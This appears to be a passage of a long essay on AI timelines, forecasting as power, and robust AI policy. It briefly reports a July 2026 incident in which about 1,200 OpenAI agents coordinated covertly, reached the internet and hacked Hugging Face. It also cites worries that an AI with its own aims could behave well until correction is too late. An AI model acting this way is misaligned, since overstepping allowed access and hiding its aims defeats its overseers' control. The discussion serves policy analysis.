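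Their calculation depends largely on *r*, the returns to research effort. Discoveries usually get harder as a field advances, so keeping the same pace takes more and more researchers. If AI systems do the research, however, each advance also increases the effective number of researchers. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growth in researchers outweighs the growing difficulty, and gradually fades if *r* is below 1. Estimates from the history of three subfields of AI put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures, which gives an *r* of about 1.4, and find that each doubling of software quality would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's progress at today's pace takes five weeks.

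The result is very sensitive to *r*. With an *r* of 1.1, the same formula gives about five years instead of 17 months. In two of the three subfields, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, where there would be no acceleration. With an *r* of 1.4, the formula reaches infinite progress after about 19 months, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down at the extreme. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time for one trip round the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model after training it. A shortage of computing power for experiments might also prevent the explosion, but Chan and colleagues call the evidence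 on this mixed.

They nevertheless think that governments should urgently find out how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to slow or stop it, and prepare society for the effects. Much of this has to happen in advance, because an intelligence explosion would be faster than normal policymaking and legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

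This is the argument from lead time, and it does not require an intelligence explosion to be the most likely outcome. But the proposals differ greatly in their drawbacks. A duty to report figures on automation might be worthwhile even if an explosion is quite unlikely, whereas a limit on how fast capabilities may grow would delay medical cures along with dangers. Chan and colleagues say that policymakers must weigh such drawbacks, but they do not say how probable an explosion would have to be to justify each measure.

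### What to do early

Even someone who accepts the argument need not start with the remedy itself. In his 2014 essay *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, Ord asked which kinds of work are worth more if done early. He thought direct work on a threat is usually worth more later, because the further away a threat is, the less people can tell about its form or how to deal with it. A researcher trying to make AI safe in 1985 would probably have studied programs with hand-written rules, and little of that work would apply to the systems of 2026.

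Other kinds of work lose value if people put them off. A field's course is easier to change before its methods and institutions have settled. Training improves everything a person does afterwards, and new recruits can recruit others. Some research has to be done in sequence because each step depends on the result of the last, so hiring a thousand people in the final year will not make up for lost time. Ord concluded that people should concentrate on planning, training and building the field over the following decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks until after that.

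Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a year of direct research is worth 1 unit now and 3 units in ten years, when researchers will understand the threat better. Someone who spends this year training two people, each of whom does a year of research in ten years, contributes 6 units instead of the 1 they would contribute by doing the research now. But if the threat is two years away, the trainees may not be ready in time, and it is better to do the research now.

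The example leaves out a risk of building a field early. The founders can't predict the future any better than anyone else, and if they are wrong about what advanced AI will be like, they will pass that mistake on to the people they train.

### Five years and thirty years

Ord's distinction means that a change of timeline can alter what kind of work makes sense, as well as how much. Suppose the trustee who expected advanced AI in fifty years now expects it in thirty, and agrees with his colleague that the foundation should put most of its money into keeping such systems under control. Because the colleague still expects them in five years, the two will probably disagree about almost every grant.

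She would fund methods that work on systems much like today's, such as monitoring the AI agents that do research and keeping them off the open internet. She would hire experienced people from computer security rather than pay for doctorates, since the first graduates would finish about when the systems arrived. She would also want emergency plans and measures that governments could take under existing law. He would expect most of her technical work to be obsolete by 2056. He would rather fund doctorates, theoretical work that does not depend on current designs, and the slow negotiation of treaties. He might also invest part of the money and let better-informed successors spend it.

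Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, changed his work as his forecast changed. He had long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026, he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" and announced that he was joining the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce that risk, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

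Most people are less sure than the two trustees. For someone who gives the five-year timeline a 20% chance and the thirty-year one 80%, there is a case for spending more than a fifth of the money on the early scenario. If advanced AI is thirty years away, other people will have another twenty-five years to work on it, and they will know more. If it is five years away, only the people working now can help, provided five years is long enough to achieve something useful.

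### Waiting for better evidence

Ord concedes in his essay that waiting has advantages. These matter more for laws than for research, because a mistaken law may last for decades, while a researcher can abandon a mistaken theory. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. Within months, developers were getting large improvements by letting models compute for longer when answering a question, and a threshold based on training leaves out that computation. The European Commission can revise the figure, but some laws are harder to adjust.

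Critics may add that people would have many opportunities to notice the danger and step in before AI could threaten humanity's existence. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It amounts to a claim that warning times are long, which is plausible if AI develops gradually. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that a system with aims of its own might behave well until it was too late to correct it. In an intelligence explosion, several checkpoints might also pass within a few months inside a company, without anyone outside knowing.

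An incident in July 2026 could support either side. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chan and colleagues cite this as a sign that people could lose control of more capable systems. But it was also the kind of checkpoint the critics have in mind, since people found out and could learn from it before anything worse happened.

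*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies to calls for patience. It agrees that policy needs evidence but argues that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks. Companies hold much of it and choose what to disclose. Researchers study easily measured harms more than diffuse ones, and there is no record of harms that have never happened. A government that regulates only on strong evidence will therefore tend to neglect certain kinds of risk. The paper adds that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s demanded more evidence to delay regulation.

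They propose that regulation should first aim to produce evidence. Their fifteen suggestions include registers of AI models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Most would require companies to disclose information without restricting what they build.

This is a good answer to the idea that evidence will turn up if governments wait. A better estimate of *r*, for instance, would require figures that only companies have on how they divide their research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. If the forecast proved wrong, a reporting rule would have taken some time and money, but a legislature could repeal it.

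The reply is weaker where the rules go beyond reporting. The warnings about tobacco and fossil fuels were right, and by the 1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. These cases show that an industry can misuse demands for evidence, but not that every such demand is a delaying tactic. Some precautions are also hard to reverse, and anyone who takes irreversible harm seriously should count the harm they could do. If a government acquires the power to shut down AI research at particular data centres, it may keep that power even if no intelligence explosion comes. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one.

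The case for waiting is also stronger on a thirty-year timeline. Reports on the systems of 2026 may reveal little about those of 2056, and the rest will become known only with time. Someone who expects that timeline could support reporting rules and still oppose detailed restrictions on systems that nobody can yet describe.

A partial solution is to decide in advance what evidence would be enough. Sarma and colleagues suggest setting triggers for reconsidering one's plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to act before the harm. Anthropic's figure, which measures something slightly different, rose from 1% to 26% in five months, while many laws take years to pass. So legislators might have to pass a law now that would take effect only when the trigger was reached. This would postpone most of the burden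 until there was better evidence, but they would still be writing the law with today's understanding of AI.

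## The case that predictions are a use of power

Many of the best-known AI forecasts, including the September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion, come at least partly from people building the technology. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, finds this worrying and considers it a very old practice. In *Prophecy* (2026), a book about prediction from ancient oracles to machine learning, she argues that people who claim to know the future are often seeking power over those who believe them.

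*The Power of Prophecy from Apollo to AI*, Literary Hub's extract from the book, describes the oracle at Delphi as a business. Visitors had to provide a sheep for sacrifice, and the priests could take a cut of the meat and then sell the skin to tanners. Herodotus reports that people sometimes accused the priestesses of taking bribes to deliver convenient political messages. Véliz thinks technology executives now play the oracle's part. In a podcast interview, *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), she argues that when an executive says everyone will soon use AI for everything, he is trying to get people to believe him and buy the AI he sells, not to work out whether the claim is true.

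### Veiled commands

Her argument draws on the British philosopher J. L. Austin, whose Harvard lectures became the book *How to Do Things with Words*. Austin pointed out that people often use a sentence to do something rather than describe something. An official who pronounces a couple married is marrying them, and a parent who tells a child that she has to clean her room is giving an order. Philosophers call these speech acts.

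Véliz thinks that many predictions are commands phrased as descriptions. In another interview, *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she says that someone who tells you it will rain tomorrow is really telling you to take an umbrella. Predictions about society have an even stronger effect, because people change their expectations when they hear them, and the strength of the effect depends on who is speaking. If a financial agency says that a country is heading for trouble, investors may leave and so cause the trouble. In *AI is the new Oracle of Delphi. That’s bad news*, Véliz (2026) calls predictions "closer to commands than descriptions" and says that people who believe them and act on them are obeying.

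"Command" is too strong for most of these examples. Austin distinguished what a speaker does in saying something, such as ordering or warning, from what happens because she said it. The agency's report may make investors sell, but the agency has not ordered them to, and they sell because they want to keep their money. A walker who hears the rain forecast goes back for an umbrella only because he wants to stay dry, and a farmer might welcome the same forecast. The examples do show influence, which is enough for much of Véliz's argument. Someone who can move a market by speaking has power whether or not she gives orders. Influence of this kind may even be harder to resist than an order, since people usually notice when someone is giving them one.

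A speech act can also be true or false. Someone who shouts that there is a bull in the field is giving a warning, and what they say is true if the bull is there. So a forecast about AI could be correct even if it is an attempt to sell something.

### People and things

Véliz distinguishes predictions about people from predictions about things. A weather forecast can't make it rain, but a student whose teacher tells her she will fail may well do worse as a result. Authorities in ancient Rome at various times banned prophecies of the emperor's death because such prophecies tended to lead to his murder.

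Véliz's main modern example is hiring software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every employer uses the same software and it rejects forty applicants, twenty-five of whom would have been good employees. The employers' records will not show those twenty-five mistakes, because nobody knows how well a person would have done a job they never got. The software may even look accurate, because the people it rated unemployable are still unemployed. Véliz compares self-fulfilling prophecies to perfect crimes because they produce no error signal.

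In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) makes a similar distinction for a different reason. He argues that projecting past data forward can work for weather, which obeys physical laws, but that societies follow no fixed laws. Some police forces bought software that tried to predict the location of crimes as if they were earthquakes, and in some cases fewer than one prediction in a hundred was accurate. Rehak objects that such predictions fail, whereas Véliz worries more about predictions that come true because they change people's lives. Both can happen, but they call for different remedies. Better data might help with the failures, but it would not show how someone would have performed in a job she didn't get.

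Forecasts of advanced AI include claims about what people will do and about what the technology can do. Véliz's argument applies to the claims about people, because whether a company will buy a certain amount of computing power depends a great deal on what its investors have heard. The argument doesn't apply to whether that much computing power would produce a system that can carry out a month-long research project, since what people say about it has no effect on the result. Finding that out still requires studying the technology.

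### Money before there is a product

Sociologists have a version of this view that does not require anyone to be seeking power. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that expectations give many ventures in science and technology their momentum, especially before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep paying although nobody has shown that it is useful. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), the field's usual reference, introduced a journal issue on how expectations attract money, allies and rules to a technology that does not yet exist. A promise gives investors a reason to pay, researchers a common goal and officials something to regulate. Once committed, they all have some reason to keep supporting it.

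This isn't sinister in itself. A laboratory that wants to develop a vaccine also has to persuade people to pay for something that may not work. The sociological account explains how promises help to build things, but it doesn't distinguish honest promises from dishonest ones.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) thinks hype about AGI differs from ordinary hype, which rises around a particular product and fades when the product disappoints. He uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time. Nobody can check these promises now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer. The vagueness of the term "AGI" also helps sustain the hype. He cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to count AGI as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits, a very different test from matching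 people across most intellectual work.

He argues that AGI's promoters present it as both near and distant. Calling it near gives investors a reason to invest now and governments a reason not to interfere, while calling it decades off means nobody has to answer for a missed date. He cites statements by company leaders. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. The following month Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said that AGI's effects would begin in 2030.

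These statements do not contradict each other as much as Belsunces Gonçalves suggests. They come from four people, and Altman was talking about superintelligence rather than AGI. If "a few thousand" days means two to four thousand, his estimate runs from 2030 to 2035, which is not far off. Legg's date is close to the dates others gave thirteen or fourteen years later, which does not fit the receding horizon that Belsunces Gonçalves describes. Amodei did say both "soon" and "perhaps much later", but anyone who was sincerely very uncertain would say both.

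He also claims that the dates often shift with funding cycles and competition, but he does not compare the two. One test would be to compare what the same executive told investors and regulators in the same month. If the executive regularly gave investors the earlier date, that would be good evidence of manipulation. Quotations from different people, chosen by no stated method, are weak evidence of it.

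### How a forecast can bring its event nearer

A forecast that AGI is close could help bring it about as follows. Investors who believe the forecast give an AI company more money because they fear missing out. The company uses the money to hire researchers and buy computing power, so its systems improve sooner than they otherwise would. Its rivals take the spending and the improvement as evidence that the forecast was right and raise money of their own. Governments may then join in because they do not want another country to build AGI first.

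Belsunces Gonçalves reports that OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, explicitly to fund research towards AGI. It was the largest funding round ever held by a private technology start-up. Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project endorsed by President Trump, was justified on similar grounds and by the need to stay ahead of competitors. But investors had also seen that a great many people were already using ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from the size of the investment how much of it was due to forecasts and how much to a successful product.

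In 2018, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried about the last step, from company rivalry to national rivalry. They argued that talk of a race for AI could be dangerous even before any race began, because countries that believe they are in one have a reason to cut corners on safety and treat each other as enemies. Such talk could also start a race. Their paper argued that these risks existed but did not measure what race rhetoric had done. Military think tanks now compare AGI to nuclear weapons and warn of an arms race between the United States and China.

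A forecast can fulfil itself only to a limited extent. If present methods cannot produce AGI, spending more on them will not produce it, and the investors will lose their money. A forecast can also speed something up without coming true. Suppose AGI would have arrived in 2045, but an executive predicts it for 2030 and the resulting investment brings it forward nine years, to 2036. His forecast would still be wrong by six years.

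### How a warning can make itself false

A warning can have the opposite effect. People hear that a harm is coming, believe it, find that they can do something about it, and do it in time. The harm then never happens, and the warning looks like a false alarm. (Boasts can defeat themselves too. As Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, tells the story, Muhammad Ali predicted before a fight in 1971 that Joe Frazier would be no contest, which made Frazier fight harder than ever and win.)

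Early warnings about algorithmic discrimination are probably the best example in AI of predictions that helped reduce the harm they described, if Seth Lazar is right that they are part of the reason it has done less damage than people feared. A successful warning can look like an error because the predicted harm didn't happen, which is the reverse of the problem with hiring software, where self-fulfilling predictions hide their errors. This makes it hard to judge forecasters by their record, since anyone who predicted a catastrophe that didn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim is more believable if the forecaster said beforehand what precautions would prevent the harm, if people then took them, and if the harm did occur in places where nobody did.

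Many warnings about AI have not led to precautions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter received worldwide coverage, but developers went on to train much more powerful systems.

The same warning might also encourage both caution and a race. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a race between an American company and a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings the race leads to human extinction, and in the other the Americans slow down. The forecasters said that the scenario was not a recommendation and that they hoped to start a discussion about how to reach a better future. In an interview in May 2025, JD Vance, the American vice-president, said that he had read it, but he also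 wondered what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. He may well have had that worry before he read the scenario, so the interview is not evidence that the scenario encouraged a race. Still, people who publish a warning to slow their readers down cannot be sure that it will not have the opposite effect.

The trustees from the earlier example can work out what this risk means for someone deciding whether to publish a forecast. Suppose again that the possible harm is 10,000 units, that its probability is 0.2, and that work already under way would reduce it by 2%. The expected harm is

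0.2 × 10,000 × 0.98 = 1,960 units.

Now suppose that publishing an alarming forecast would double the effect of the precautions to 4%, but would also attract enough new developers to raise the probability to 0.25. The expected harm would then be

0.25 × 10,000 × 0.96 = 2,400 units,

so the warning does more harm than good. At the higher probability, the precautions would have to reduce the harm by about 22% before publication was worthwhile. If publication did not attract any developers, even a small improvement in the precautions would justify it. Someone who publishes a forecast to make people safer is therefore also making a forecast about her readers, and she may have much less evidence for that one.

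### The climate promise

People can also use a forecast to excuse harm that is happening now. In October 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI companies, told an energy conference in Washington that the world was not going to meet its climate goals anyway. He said he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back.

Schmidt's argument depends on two forecasts: that the goals are out of reach, and that AI will make up for missing them. If both are right, limiting the electricity that AI uses would give up a remedy for very little gain. In 2025 the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres had used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, roughly 1.5% of the world's electricity. This supports his argument somewhat, since even closing every data centre would have left more than 98% of consumption unchanged. But the agency also expected data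 centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Unlike Schmidt's forecast of AI's benefits, this one includes a date and a quantity.

Rehak gives two reasons to doubt the benefit. The first is the rebound effect. AI can make cooling data centres more efficient, but cheaper cooling also makes it profitable to build more of them, so total energy use may still rise. The second is that people already know about deforestation, overfishing and rising carbon dioxide. He thinks the main obstacle to action is a conflict of interests that no AI system can settle.

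The second reason is less convincing for inventions than for information. A much cheaper battery would ease the political conflict by reducing what people have to give up, even if it added nothing to our knowledge of the climate. Rehak's rebound example also shows only that efficiency gains can disappear, not how often they do. Even so, the promise of a better battery justifies electricity for systems that might help to invent one, but not for a data centre that generates advertisements.

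Schmidt's first forecast is the more troubling of the two because officials who expect to miss the target may relax limits on emissions, which would make them more likely to miss it. Véliz and Green discuss a comparison from Hannah Arendt, who said that arguing against a tyrant's prediction is like arguing with a murderer who predicts that his victim will be dead tomorrow, when one should rescue the victim. The comparison is unfair to someone who only thinks that governments are badly organised, but the advice to act rather than argue still applies.

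### Interested forecasters and sceptical ones

An executive who predicts AGI by 2030 in order to raise money may still be right. Drug companies have an interest in saying that their drugs work, and many of the drugs do. The executive's interest is a reason to rely less on his word and to look for evidence from other sources, but it is not a reason to believe that his prediction is false.

Véliz's answer is that "even when predictions are sincere, they can create currents of political influence", a line Martin Cohen quotes in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a sceptical review of her book. Her complaint about influence can hold even if the forecast is true and the forecaster is honest. But the trustees still have a budget to divide, and they need to know how likely advanced AI is. They cannot work that out from who benefits from a forecast. Véliz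 advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance". This is good advice for a student whose teacher expects her to fail, but someone who has just heard a hurricane warning should not follow it.

Sceptical forecasts are speech acts too. In May 2023 Altman warned American senators about the dangers of AGI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus told the same hearing that AGI was not that close. Each gave the senators reasons to prefer one kind of law over another. Véliz also makes a forecast when she says of AI much smarter than people, "We're very far away from that". On her theory, this amounts to telling listeners not to prepare for it. It also fits badly with her claim, in the same interview, that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting their field's future. She could reply that she was describing present systems, which still make mistakes that no person would make.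 But concluding from those mistakes that much smarter AI is "very far away" requires an estimate of how fast the systems are improving.

Belsunces Gonçalves has the same difficulty. He calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", although he says elsewhere that its feasibility is controversial. Even saying that nobody knows what will happen can be a use of power, as it was when tobacco and fossil-fuel companies demanded more evidence.

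### Are there facts about the future?

Véliz's most general claim is that no prediction is a fact. She argues that facts belong to the present and the past, because what has not happened does not exist and there are no facts about what doesn't exist. Cohen replies that two and two will still make four tomorrow and that the sun will rise in the east. The arithmetic is a poor counterexample because it is not really about tomorrow. The sunrise is a better one, though Véliz could say that predicting it is only making an extremely good guess.

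Philosophers have argued about whether there are facts about the future since Aristotle asked whether it is already true or false that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. If it is already true, the admirals seem to have no choice about fighting. One response is that the statement is neither true nor false until tomorrow. Another is that it may be true today, but only because of what the admirals will freely decide tomorrow, just as a statement about yesterday is true because of what they did then. Véliz connects freedom with the absence of facts about the future, but on the second view such facts exist and people are still free.

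The dispute makes little difference to setting priorities. Even if there is no fact yet about how a coin will land, the probability of heads is one half, and someone can bet on it sensibly. If there are already facts about when AGI will arrive, nobody has access to them, so people need probabilities either way. Véliz seems to allow for this when she tells McBrien and colleagues that a prediction can at best be an educated guess, or a hypothesis that people later confirm or reject. Later in the interview she says that predictions cannot be verified or falsified. That is true for an applicant who wants to contest a rejection today, but a forecast that AGI will arrive by 2030 can eventually be checked, provided that the forecaster has said what would count as AGI.

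### Preparing more and predicting less

In her book, Véliz advises people who want to be resilient to prepare instead of predicting. When McBrien asked why they could not do both, Véliz said she encourages both and looks at a weather app every day. She also approves of using AI to predict which molecules might make good antibiotics, because researchers then test the promising ones in a laboratory. She wants to restrict predictions about individuals, especially in hiring and criminal justice, where a forecast works like a verdict. She accepts forecasts about whole populations for purposes such as public health and supply chains.

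This position is more moderate and workable than "don't predict". A hospital can train its staff and keep spare beds without knowing what the next epidemic will be, but someone has to estimate how many beds it might need. Véliz's restriction would cover the hiring software but not most forecasts about advanced AI, which concern a technology and its effects on whole societies. For these forecasts, she offers a change of attitude more than a rule. She wants people to treat a forecast as a guess about a future they can still change, and to ask whether they want that future.

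She is most critical of forecasts that end this discussion. In her conversation with Green, she complains that people use existential risk as a trump card. She says some philosophers have argued that extinction would be so terrible that governments should watch everyone constantly to prevent it, and that these philosophers don't count the harm a totalitarian state would do. Such states tend to murder some of their own people, for whom the state is an existential threat. Her objection would stand even if the risk were real, because an accurate estimate of that risk would not show that total surveillance would reduce it, or that nothing less oppressive would work as well.

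## The case for priorities that do not rest on one timeline

Véliz's advice to prepare more and predict less is easiest to follow when one preparation suits many futures, as a hospital's spare beds are useful in most epidemics. The equivalent for AI is less obvious, since the trustees with five-year and thirty-year timelines could agree on almost no grants. Seth Lazar would have the trustees ask what would follow if AI acquired a particular ability, without predicting whether or when it will. Other writers look for robust measures, which do acceptably well on any timeline.

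### Anticipation without dates

Lazar's approach belongs to anticipatory ethics, which tries to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to change its design or use. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, described a cautious way of doing this and a more ambitious one. The cautious way considers only features that nearly every use of a technology will share. For example, engineers developing nuclear power knew early on that any reactor would produce radioactive waste. The ambitious way forecasts particular devices and how people will use them. Brey preferred it because it can uncover many more problems. He thought ethicists could learn about the technology itself from engineers, but should draw on forecasting studies and panels of experts to anticipate its products and uses. Ideally, they would produce a dated list of future products and uses. He admitted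 that any such list would omit many that later appeared and include some that never did.

In his 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar also wants to study particular abilities, but without attaching dates to them. He thinks a technology calls for anticipation when it is advancing fast, when a discovery could spread through society soon after researchers make it, when the best and worst outcomes are far apart, and when people can still influence which outcome they get. He argues that AI meets all four conditions, though he concedes that the second is contentious. To support the second, he contrasts Google's original search method, which took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, with Facebook, which by 2010 could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months. To support the fourth, he compares AI with human cloning. An ethicist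 can advise a government on whether to allow cloning but cannot adjust the procedure to suit human values, while AI developers decide much of how their systems behave.

The method works best within what Lazar calls the technological horizon, the futures that people can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions. If ethicists imagine any system they like, almost nothing constrains their speculation, and there is no existing design to change. If they also let society change freely, they have to predict the economy as well as the AI system. Lazar therefore asks what hazards and opportunities would arise under present institutions if plausible extensions of today's systems acquired a certain ability.

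A hazard, in this sense, is a feature that makes a bad outcome more likely but not certain. Lazar's example is the AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks without constant supervision. Agents might remain unreliable for years, learn to use a computer as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. Lazar does not choose between these futures, but points out that companies will release agents into an economy where a few large platforms already have considerable power over their users. Someone who lets an agent do her shopping, book her travel and answer her letters gives the company that controls it some influence over all three, so agents would tend to concentrate power further. With two colleagues, he has argued for agents that act for their users instead of for the platforms.

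Lazar does not predict that platforms will control everyone's agents, since competition law or a better design might prevent it. He thus keeps the "if" that Nordmann accused ethicists of dropping. He also wants ethicists to look for good uses of a technology, but he thinks academic reviewers discourage this because they often accept speculation about the dangers of technology that nobody has built and are less tolerant of speculation about its benefits.

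However, the trustees cannot decide how to divide their money from a list of hazards alone. Conditional analysis can help them estimate how large a harm would be (the 10,000 units in their calculation) and how much early work might reduce it (the 2%), but it does not give them a value for *p*. Lazar is right that the relative likelihood of his three futures for agents is not the only interesting question, but a foundation with one budget still has to consider it.

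### Three ways of approaching transformative AI

Transformative AI is a harder case because it would change the institutions that Lazar's method holds fixed. He defines such AI partly by abilities that nobody can now foresee in detail. Dario Amodei has written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Lazar thinks predicting what such a system would discover is like predicting the result of asking a genie for unlimited wishes. He still suggests three ways to approach the subject.

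The most cautious approach is to examine a company's vision of the future on its own terms. For example, a laboratory may say it will build a safe superintelligence. Even if the system did exactly what its developers intended, it might take decisions away from voters, and people who relied on it might lose the ability to solve problems for themselves. Lazar concludes that a laboratory that has not considered how the public would control its system is already putting democracy at risk. This approach does not require a timeline, and it is close to what Nordmann wanted ethicists to do with technological promises.

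A bolder approach is to ask which assumptions of present theories and institutions transformative AI would undermine. Most political theories assume that persons have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. If some software agents counted as persons, they could copy themselves, merge or divide. The rule of one person, one vote presupposes that voters cannot gain votes by copying themselves. Philosophers who take this approach can set out the requirements that a replacement for the rule must meet without proposing the replacement themselves.

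The most ambitious approach is to work out a moral or political theory for a world with transformative AI. Lazar thinks this is more defensible if the theorist explains, step by step, how present society would turn into the new one. He admits that this is difficult without the overall predictions he wanted to avoid.

The second approach probably offers the most relative to how much it assumes. Someone can notice that elections depend on voters being hard to copy, even without knowing what the copies would be like or when they would appear. A complete theory of politics among digital persons would depend on many such details, and getting them wrong would waste most of the work.

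### Did early warnings reduce discrimination?

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is his claim that early warnings limited the damage from algorithmic discrimination. He grants that a wrongful arrest is severe for the person arrested, but adds that a million of them would be worse than eight. His examples include Google software that classified photographs in a racist way, early search results for the phrase "black girls", and facial recognition that was more accurate for some groups than for others. He says people found each fault early and the product improved as a result.

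But these products already existed, and people found the faults by examining what the software did. The cases therefore show a quick response to present harm at least as much as foresight. Lazar partly allows for this when he says that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". Nordmann, who advised ethicists to wait for real problems, could cite the same cases to support his advice.

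Slow adoption may also have limited the damage. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behavior in order to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods, and none involved the newest kinds of machine learning. If few institutions used modern machine learning for such decisions, it could not have discriminated on a large scale, with or without warnings. Some institutions may have held back because of the warnings. Older statistical methods can discriminate too, so slow adoption explains at most why machine learning did not make things much worse.

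Comparing companies would help to separate the explanations. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second round of tests in 2019. The three companies named in the first audit had greatly reduced those mistakes, while two companies it had not covered did considerably worse.

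This is fairly good evidence that public criticism improves products. It does not show how many people avoided harm as a result, or that anyone could have found the faults before the software went on sale. Records of systems that companies or governments abandoned before launch because of a warning would be better evidence of foresight. Researchers could also compare places where officials heard the warnings with similar places where they did not. They would also need a measure of the harm, which Lazar does not provide.

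### Agreement on measures without agreement on reasons

People who cannot agree on a timeline may still agree on what to do. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons and leave the reasons unsettled. For example, people who think nature has value in itself can support a law protecting an endangered species alongside people who want to protect it because it might yield a medicine.

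Stix and Maas propose that researchers who worry about near-term problems and those who worry about long-term ones cooperate on selected projects while keeping their own views. Both would benefit, for instance, from knowing whether publicly naming biased products makes firms correct them, as Raji and Buolamwini's comparison suggests it does. Someone concerned about discrimination could use the answer immediately, and someone concerned about superintelligence would learn something about how to influence the firms that might build it.

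In a recent example, people with some of the most divergent expectations in the field agreed on several policies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, while the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario expect it to transform the world radically within ten years. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor devoted part of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why it is hard to find a middle ground between these views. Two months later, they and three of the *AI 2027* forecasters published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. The article supports disclosure by developers, independent audits and more government capacity to follow the industry. It also supports keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own and preventing companies from letting it improve itself unmonitored.

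People can reach the same conclusion from opposite premises. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unlike earlier technologies, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

Such agreements can break down when circumstances change. Suppose a law on incident reporting turns up nothing serious for five years. A supporter who wanted to find out whether AI was dangerous might then accept its repeal, while one who feared a sudden loss of control would not be reassured. Agreement on a general idea may also hide disagreement about how it would work. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh warns that some proposals look good at first but fail when one traces their effects through a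 particular scenario.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favour robust measures because they distrust estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Car insurers can estimate the risk of an accident from millions of earlier ones, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Neither method works for catastrophes caused by AI, and forecasters' estimates of their probability often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

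Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures meant to build resilience, a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Some strengthen society in general, for example by protecting a free press. Others give governments more technical expertise or require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent. The measures also include early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and defences against known dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor call all of these "no regret" policies because they would help however AI develops. That overstates the case a little, since a government that spends money on audit capacity cannot spend the same money on something else.

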